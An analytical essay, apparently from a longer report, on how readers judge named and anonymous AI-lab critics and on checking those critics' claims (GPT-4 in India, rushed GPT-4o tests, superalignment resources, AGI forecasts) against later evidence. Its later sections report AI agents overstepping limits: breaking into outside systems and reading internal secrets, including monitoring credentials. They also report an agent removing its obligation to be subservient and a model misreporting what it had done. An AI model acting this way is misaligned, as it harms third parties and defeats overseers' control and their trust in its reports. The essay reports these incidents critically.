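This distinction helps to explain what Daniel Kokotajlo gained by being willing to forfeit his equity. People would expect a shareholder to keep quiet to protect the money, so his criticism should have looked sincere. His willingness to lose the equity did much less to counter a suspicion of knowledge bias. A reader who thinks that people worried about AI overestimate its dangers could accept that Kokotajlo was sincere and still discount his forecasts.

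*When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion* (Wallace, Wegener and Petty, 2020) gives evidence that people distinguish bias, meaning a skewed view of the facts, from dishonesty. Two experiments tested this distinction. Three further studies found that seeming biased could make a source less credible and less persuasive, apart from any effect of seeming dishonest, inexpert or unlikeable. A critic whom audiences consider honest can therefore still fail to convince them if they think the critic is biased.

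Applied to the AI cases, these experiments lead to the following predictions. They assume that readers know about the speaker's situation.

| Critic's situation | What readers would probably expect | Predicted effect of criticising the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up equity, or was prepared to | Silence, to protect the money | Seems more sincere, but not necessarily less biased |
| Still works at the lab | Loyalty | Seems more sincere and less biased |
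| Now works for a rival lab | Criticism, for commercial reasons or because colleagues share the view | Less persuasive, and may seem insincere |
| Now works for an advocacy group | Warnings about AI | Seems sincere but biased |
| Lost the job through dismissal | Resentment | Less persuasive, and may seem biased or insincere |

Real people often fit more than one row. Markov, for example, worked for a rival lab but stood to lose money on his equity if Musk won. Readers told only about his job would have had a reason to discount his declaration, while those told only about his equity would have had a reason to believe it. The reporter's choice of biographical details could therefore matter more than the decision to print his name.

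A sacrifice can make a source more credible only if the audience hears of it. Some reports on the June 2024 letter named no signatory, so their readers could not learn from them what Kokotajlo had risked.

#### The penalty for an expected opinion

OpenAI's remarks about critics who worked at Anthropic may have done those critics only modest damage. Wood cites a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano in which a speaker who took an expected position lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as one listeners knew nothing about.

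Wood's own experiment is also inconclusive on this point. The 288 participants in its main part, all female psychology undergraduates, read an interview with a student called Jim H. about restricting pornography on campus. Some had already learned whether he was for or against unlimited freedom of speech, so his view on pornography either matched their expectations or surprised them. Readers thought he was less biased when his view surprised them. They rated him about equally sincere either way, as one would expect if they suspected him only of a knowledge bias.

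The effect on participants' own opinions was only marginally significant. Wood reports in her results section that Jim changed more minds when his view was expected, but she states the opposite in her discussion. The discussion is probably correct, because she presents the result as a replication of the 1978 experiment and that version fits the ratings of bias. Neither group's opinion change differed reliably from that of a third group who knew nothing about Jim's background.

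#### Less attention to the argument

Wood found that people remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when his view was unexpected than when they knew nothing about him. Wood suggests that once people had decided Jim was unbiased, they paid less attention to what he said.

A good story about a critic's sacrifice might work in the same way. Readers who learn that a researcher risked a fortune may conclude that the warning is true, and not notice that the researcher has given few details. If so, going on the record would make readers more likely to believe a claim and less likely to examine it.

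Wood thought this would happen mainly when people did not care much about the topic. In an earlier experiment by Eagly and Chaiken, participants heard about topics that affected them personally, and they remembered more of the arguments from a surprising speaker. Readers who think AI threatens their job or their life might therefore look more closely at what a critic like Kokotajlo says, while those with only a passing interest might simply believe him.

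None of the speakers in these experiments had given up money or a career before speaking. The lawyer risked annoying some voters, and Jim risked nothing. Real sacrifices might have a much stronger effect, but that is an untested guess.

### What journalists learn about anonymous whistleblowers

Journalists' training may affect which details of a whistleblower's life they include. In *Teaching Journalism Students About Confidential Whistleblower Sources*, Huxford and Moore (2011) examined the six most widely used introductory news-writing textbooks in the United States, in editions published from 2007 to 2011. Two reviewers independently searched each book for terms such as "whistleblower", "shield laws" and "Deep Throat". They scored each passage from 1 (a passing reference) to 3 (extensive coverage) and noted its tone.

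A review of journalism textbooks found that they contained little about how whistleblowers differ from other anonymous sources, or about the possibility that a source has good motives. Some reporters who covered OpenAI in 2024 may have learned from these books, and might have been quick to look for a grudge or a commercial interest behind a complaint. But the review covered teaching materials, not published articles, so researchers would have to code a representative sample of the coverage to find out how newspapers frame AI insiders.

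Huxford and Moore explain why anonymity can weaken a complaint before it reaches the public. They cite three reasons from Miceli and Near's 1992 work on whistleblowing: an anonymous whistleblower loses personal credibility, loses the credibility that comes from a position in the organisation, and cannot answer an investigator's further questions. Going to a reporter reduces all three problems because the reporter knows who the source is and can call back, though readers then depend on the reporter having done so.

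Duffy examined a century of textbooks, trade press and codes of ethics. He found that unnamed attribution gained acceptance, while textbooks and guidelines put less emphasis on independently verifying what unnamed sources said. This does not prove that reporters check less in practice or use more anonymous sources. His earlier study with Ann Williams, of 1,283 front-page articles from six years between 1958 and 2008, found that the use of unnamed sources had fallen from a peak in the 1960s and 1970s.

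Editors also have a reason to prefer named sources that experiments on readers cannot capture: an unnamed source may not exist. Readers cannot detect an invented source and may rate the story as highly as a true one. In 2003 The New York Times discovered that its reporter Jayson Blair had fabricated many stories over four years. The next year USA Today found that its foreign correspondent Jack Kelley had invented many of his unnamed sources, and the paper's founder responded by banning unnamed sources.

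## What later evidence showed about the claims

Experiments on news readers can test whether people believe a claim, but not whether it is true. By December 2026, journalists, witnesses and the companies had disclosed enough information to check some of the claims critics had made since 2024.

A claim counts as confirmed if a document or an admission by the company supports it, and as contradicted if the same kind of evidence goes against it. Other claims are unresolved or are forecasts that cannot yet be checked. A second insider's matching account makes a claim more likely to be true but does not confirm it, because colleagues may have heard the story from one another.

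### GPT-4 in India

Daniel Kokotajlo made one of the most specific accusations of June 2024 in the New York Times article, reprinted by the NZ Herald, on the right-to-warn letter. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, then unreleased. The two companies' joint deployment safety board was supposed to review such models first. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft did not get the board's approval. He also said that the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

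He made the accusation under his own name, but he did not claim to have seen any of this himself.

Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board approved it.

There were already reasons to treat this denial with caution. Fortune (2023) had reported that users in India seemed to have received hostile replies from Bing's chatbot months before a columnist's conversation with it made headlines in February 2023. Microsoft had also written in 2023 that it set up the joint board's processes in 2021 and had used them on GPT-4, which is hard to reconcile with Shaw's mention of a predecessor. But the denial may have been an honest mistake. In February 2023 Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India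 since late 2020, "based on earlier models". Shaw or a colleague could have confused those tests with the later test.

#### Other witnesses

Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India, told the Senate about the test as an established fact in September 2024. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* summarises a longer account that the Wall Street Journal published later. According to the Journal, Microsoft ran the test without the joint board's approval, and an independent director of OpenAI learned of this only when an employee mentioned it after a board meeting. Altman had attended the meeting but had not brought it up.

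The New Yorker told the same story in April 2026 and named the director as Tasha McCauley. Zvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes the passage, in which an employee asks her whether she knows about "the breach" in India. The two publications describe one conversation, so they should not count as separate confirmations. But The New Yorker added a named witness, Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI at the time and later signed the right-to-warn letter. He said, "It just was kind of completely ignored."

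A month later Rosie Campbell described the Indian test under oath at the trial of Musk v. OpenAI. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said that the model itself did not pose a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent because the company would need reliable safety procedures once its technology became more powerful. She also conceded to OpenAI's lawyers that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI. These concessions make the rest of her testimony easier to believe. They also make the episode less dramatic, which may be why some reporters left it out. The Mendocino Voice (2026) gave a detailed account of her testimony and did not mention India.

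#### When Microsoft changed its account

Microsoft's confirmation matters most, because everyone else who described the test had worked at OpenAI, but it is also the worst documented part of the story. *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, from the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, says that Microsoft confirmed the use of GPT-4 after the New Yorker published its investigation. The article does not quote a statement, name a spokesperson or say whom Microsoft told.

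That date may be wrong. Madhyamam's summary is inconsistent elsewhere. It says that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the test, but also that OpenAI had advised against it and that Altman failed to mention it to the board. Toner's testimony suggests that Microsoft might have conceded the point much earlier, because she treated the matter as settled only three months after Shaw's denial. A search found no other report that dates the confirmation. It is safe to say only that Microsoft denied the claim in June 2024 and had reportedly accepted it by the time Madhyamam wrote in 2026.

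In Madhyamam's report, the confirmation covers the use of GPT-4 but not the missing approval. The best evidence that approval was missing is the sworn testimony of Toner and Campbell, which nobody appears to have contradicted. Kokotajlo's last point, that the board did nothing to stop the wider release, is less certain. Hilton's remark supports it, but Microsoft said it had obtained approval before the public launch in 2023, and if the board reviewed the product then, it took at least some action.

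#### The uncorrected denial

The NZ Herald's reprint of the Times article includes Shaw's denial, with no correction or update. Reprints often lack later changes to the original, so this one does not show whether the Times amended its own version.

The Herald has nothing to retract, because Shaw did say what the article reports. But readers who find the article today will see a second-hand accusation followed by a flat denial from one of the world's largest companies. Many would believe the company, and a one-line update would keep them from being misled.

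### Hurried tests of GPT-4o

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model. Three people, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation, said some members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed through a new set of tests to meet a May launch date chosen by OpenAI's leaders. The tests were meant to stop the model from causing catastrophic harm. Before testing began, the company had invited staff to a party to celebrate the product.

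The party is a useful detail because reporters can compare the date on the invitation with the test records. The party suggests that managers expected the model to pass, but it does not show that they would have launched it if it had failed.

OpenAI denied taking shortcuts. It later described its testing of GPT-4o in a document for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme under which companies describe their safety practices. OpenAI wrote that more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries had examined the model before its launch, with access to various versions over several months.

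Both accounts could be true. Outsiders may have spent months looking for flaws in early versions while employees rushed the formal tests for catastrophic risks at the end. The number of outside testers therefore does not show whether the formal tests were rushed. The test schedule and the testers' messages from the time might, but no outlet appears to have published them. Whether the hurry made the tests worse is also unresolved.

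IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a model's release after tests showed it could exceed its user's instructions and then misreport what it had done. The decision is to OpenAI's credit, but it came after a summer of embarrassing incidents and is poor evidence of how the company treated its testers two years earlier, in 2024.

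### What the New Yorker investigation added

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz based their New Yorker article on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, including memos by Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". They wrote that neither man's documents contained a smoking gun. Zvi, who distrusts Altman, thought the article mostly fair but said it tended to make things look suspicious. The article is most useful where it bears on specific claims that former employees had already made in public.

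William Saunders told the Senate that the leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. OpenAI had promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team later told the New Yorker that it received between 1 and 2 per cent. One researcher added that most of this was on the oldest machines, with the worst chips. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, said on the record that the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool". When he complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him that the promise had never been realistic.

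OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for work that made money. Its usage records would show how much the team received, but they are not public, so Saunders's claim remains unresolved by the strict standard. It is probably true, though, because Leike knew better than anyone whether he had struggled for resources.

The reporting on GPT-4 Turbo is more ambiguous. McCauley testified in 2026 that Altman had misled colleagues about whether the model needed a safety review. Windows Central's summary of the Wall Street Journal account mentions a screenshot, apparently from Murati's workplace messages, in which Altman said the legal team had told him that the joint board did not need to review the model. OpenAI's top lawyer contradicted this. If the screenshot is genuine, it confirms what Altman said but not that he knew it was wrong, since he could have misunderstood the lawyers.

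Reporting by Farrow and Marantz in The New Yorker supported a claim in a 2025 court brief by twelve former employees that OpenAI had used its control by a nonprofit to recruit idealistic staff. They reported that Altman told early recruits OpenAI would remain a pure nonprofit, and that programmers took large pay cuts to join.

But another episode weakens the brief's argument that nonprofit control would protect the charter's promise to help a safety-conscious rival. Amodei had asked Altman to preserve that promise in a deal with Microsoft. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. He recalled that Altman denied the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he does not remember this. The nonprofit's control of OpenAI at the time had not kept the provision out.

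### Saunders on stolen models

Saunders had also told the Senate that security flaws would have let hundreds of engineers steal OpenAI's best models. No published record identifies the flaws he meant or shows when the company fixed them.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 might seem to vindicate the former employees' claims. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool the company used to monitor its cybersecurity.

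However, Saunders, who left OpenAI in February 2024, was talking about human engineers who could take models. More than two years later, the agents exploited a different weakness, a flaw in the machines their test environment ran on. OpenAI could have fixed everything Saunders had in mind and still been open to this attack. The incident still makes it easier to believe that security inside the company lagged behind the power of its models, as does the account of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who said he had warned the board about security. But Aschenbrenner worked on the same team as Saunders, and the two may have been worried about the same things for the same reasons.

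### Forecasts of AGI by 2027

In June 2024 Kokotajlo gave a 50 per cent chance that AGI would arrive by 2027. If he meant the end of that year, that date is about 13 months away. Saunders told the Senate in September 2024 that AGI was plausible in as little as three years, which would be September 2027. Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it, but he gave no date for AGI's arrival, so nobody can check that forecast.

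The best-known measure of AI progress, the "time horizon", has risen quickly since then. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, which METR published on 20 November 2026, reports that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

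If that rate held until the end of 2027, the horizon would double nearly four more times and reach about 350 hours, or roughly two months of full-time work. This makes Kokotajlo's forecast look much less eccentric than it did in 2024. But the trend may not hold, METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a model that succeeds half the time is too unreliable to do an employee's job. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and much of that work is very different from software tasks with checkable answers.

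Kokotajlo gave even odds that AGI would arrive by the end of 2027, so the outcome will not show whether he was right. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better. Kokotajlo will score 0.25 either way, while someone who had said 10 per cent would score 0.81 if AGI arrived and 0.01 if it did not. His forecast can therefore be judged only against other people's, and people may still disagree over whether AGI has arrived.

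His estimate of a 70 per cent chance that advanced AI will destroy or catastrophically harm humanity has no deadline. It may never be possible to check, because in the worst case nobody would survive to do so.

### Whether AI companies share what they know

The right-to-warn letter's central claim was that AI companies have important information about risks and cannot all be relied on to share it voluntarily. This is a modest claim, because one company withholding such information would be enough to support it. Events involving OpenAI's agents tested the claim in 2026.

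| Became public in 2026 | Incident | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced it; OpenAI said within a week that the agents were its own |
| 4 September | Agents hijack a German-language wiki | Outside investigators found it, and Reuters reported it |
| 16 September | Six further incidents | OpenAI published them |
| 23 September | Agents breach an Australian Medicare site | The New York Times reported it |
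| 25 September | Agents involve US government websites | The New York Times reported it |
| 16 October | Four further incidents | OpenAI published them |

#### The delays

When Hugging Face announced the break-in, it did not say whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI then came forward and called the incident "unprecedented" (Cyber Daily, *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident*, 2026). At the end of July, Hugging Face published a detailed report, while OpenAI offered a short list (Forlini, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026).

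OpenAI's technical report followed on 26 August, along with reports by two independent research firms. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) still found matters the company had not disclosed. Investigating an attack of this kind takes some time, so a wait of about six weeks is not damning by itself.

The other cases are worse for OpenAI. Koch and colleagues wrote that the company had kept at least one incident quiet for weeks until outsiders found it, and cited a congressman's complaint that it was "refusing to tell" members of Congress about others. They were arguing against self-regulation, but the order of events does not depend on their opinion. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that in the Australian case, the agent broke in during June and the government did not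 learn of it until September. Altman said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

#### What OpenAI published itself

OpenAI also disclosed a good deal that outsiders might never have found, including its agents' theft of internal secrets. In September it released six incident reports together. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) described them as the first under a new disclosure framework. In one, an agent had removed an "obligation to be subservient". *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was also introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally. ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) included OpenAI's promise to track such behaviour more closely in its headline.

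*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June. The company rated two of the last four "critical", but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

The letter's signatories did not anticipate that delay. They assumed that companies knew about the risks and might keep quiet. If nobody at OpenAI had noticed an incident, no employee could have warned anyone about it, even with strong legal protection. The case of the two employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack is closest to the situation the letter described, because they knew of a danger that the public could not have learned about.

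It is hard to know how much OpenAI would have published if Hugging Face had kept silent. OpenAI released its disclosure framework two months after Hugging Face's announcement. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta also did not say until after the attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing. They may only have started looking for such incidents then.

Altman's admission and the dates confirm the letter's claim in the case of OpenAI in 2026. They do not show that a right to disclose confidential information was the best remedy, since most of these cases came out through victims, outside investigators, reporters or the company. Some in the industry now prefer binding requirements. Microsoft, which had denied Kokotajlo's story, cited "loss-of-control incidents" from the previous six months in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) and called for mandatory government tests of the most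 advanced models before release.

### Accuracy and ease of checking

| Claim | Speaker | Form | Company's reply | Later evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements threatened vested equity | Anonymous sources; Kokotajlo | News report | It had never cancelled anyone's equity | Leaked contracts; Altman's apology | Confirmed |
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval | Kokotajlo | Newspaper interview | Microsoft denied using any OpenAI model | Microsoft's reported confirmation; testimony of Toner and Campbell | Confirmed on the use of GPT-4; strong support on the missing approval |
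| The board did nothing to stop the wider release | Kokotajlo | Newspaper interview | Microsoft had approval for the 2023 launch | Hilton's remark | Unresolved |
| OpenAI hurried the safety tests of GPT-4o | Three anonymous sources | News report | No shortcuts | OpenAI's account of outside testing | Unresolved |
| OpenAI's contracts broke SEC rules | Anonymous complainants | SEC complaint | Its policy protected whistleblowers | No public action by the SEC | Unresolved |
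| Engineers could have stolen OpenAI's best models | Saunders | Senate testimony | None found | A different security failure in 2026 | Unresolved |
| The superalignment team struggled for resources | Saunders | Senate testimony | OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for profitable work | Leike and other insiders | Unresolved, but probably true |
| Altman misled colleagues about the review of GPT-4 Turbo | McCauley | Trial testimony | None found | A screenshot described in the press | Unresolved |
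| OpenAI used nonprofit control to recruit staff | Twelve former employees | Proposed amicus brief | The nonprofit would remain | New Yorker interviews | Unresolved, but probably true |
| AI companies cannot all be relied on to share risk information | 13 current and former lab staff | Open letter | General statement about its safety record | The 2026 agent incidents | Confirmed for OpenAI |
| The dismissed researchers kept to their mandates | Korbak, Balesni and Wang | Open letter | A pattern of misconduct | None published | Unresolved |
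| A 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2027 | Kokotajlo | Newspaper interview | None found | Rapid growth in METR's time horizons | Forecast not yet due |
| AGI is plausible within three years | Saunders | Senate testimony | None found | The same | Forecast not yet due |

No document or admission has contradicted any of these claims. This is weaker support for the claims than it may seem, because the companies hold most of the records and rarely publish them, even to defend themselves. Of the companies' replies, Microsoft's denial was apparently false, and OpenAI's first statement about equity left out the threat in its contracts.

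The table does not show that named speakers were more accurate than anonymous ones. Vox's anonymous sources were right about the exit agreements. The other two anonymous claims are unresolved, as are most of the named ones. With so few cases, a real difference could easily go unnoticed. The named critics also made more forecasts and broader judgements, which are harder to confirm than the wording of a contract.

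Named speakers' claims were somewhat easier to check, but only when someone followed them up. The Indian test is the best example. Kokotajlo gave a country, a year, a product and the name of a review board. An anonymous source could have supplied the same details, but senators, reporters and lawyers could ask former insiders such as Toner, Hilton and Campbell about the test once they were willing to appear under their own names. Saunders was just as available, but the senators did not follow up his claim about stolen models, and nobody has published the missing details since.
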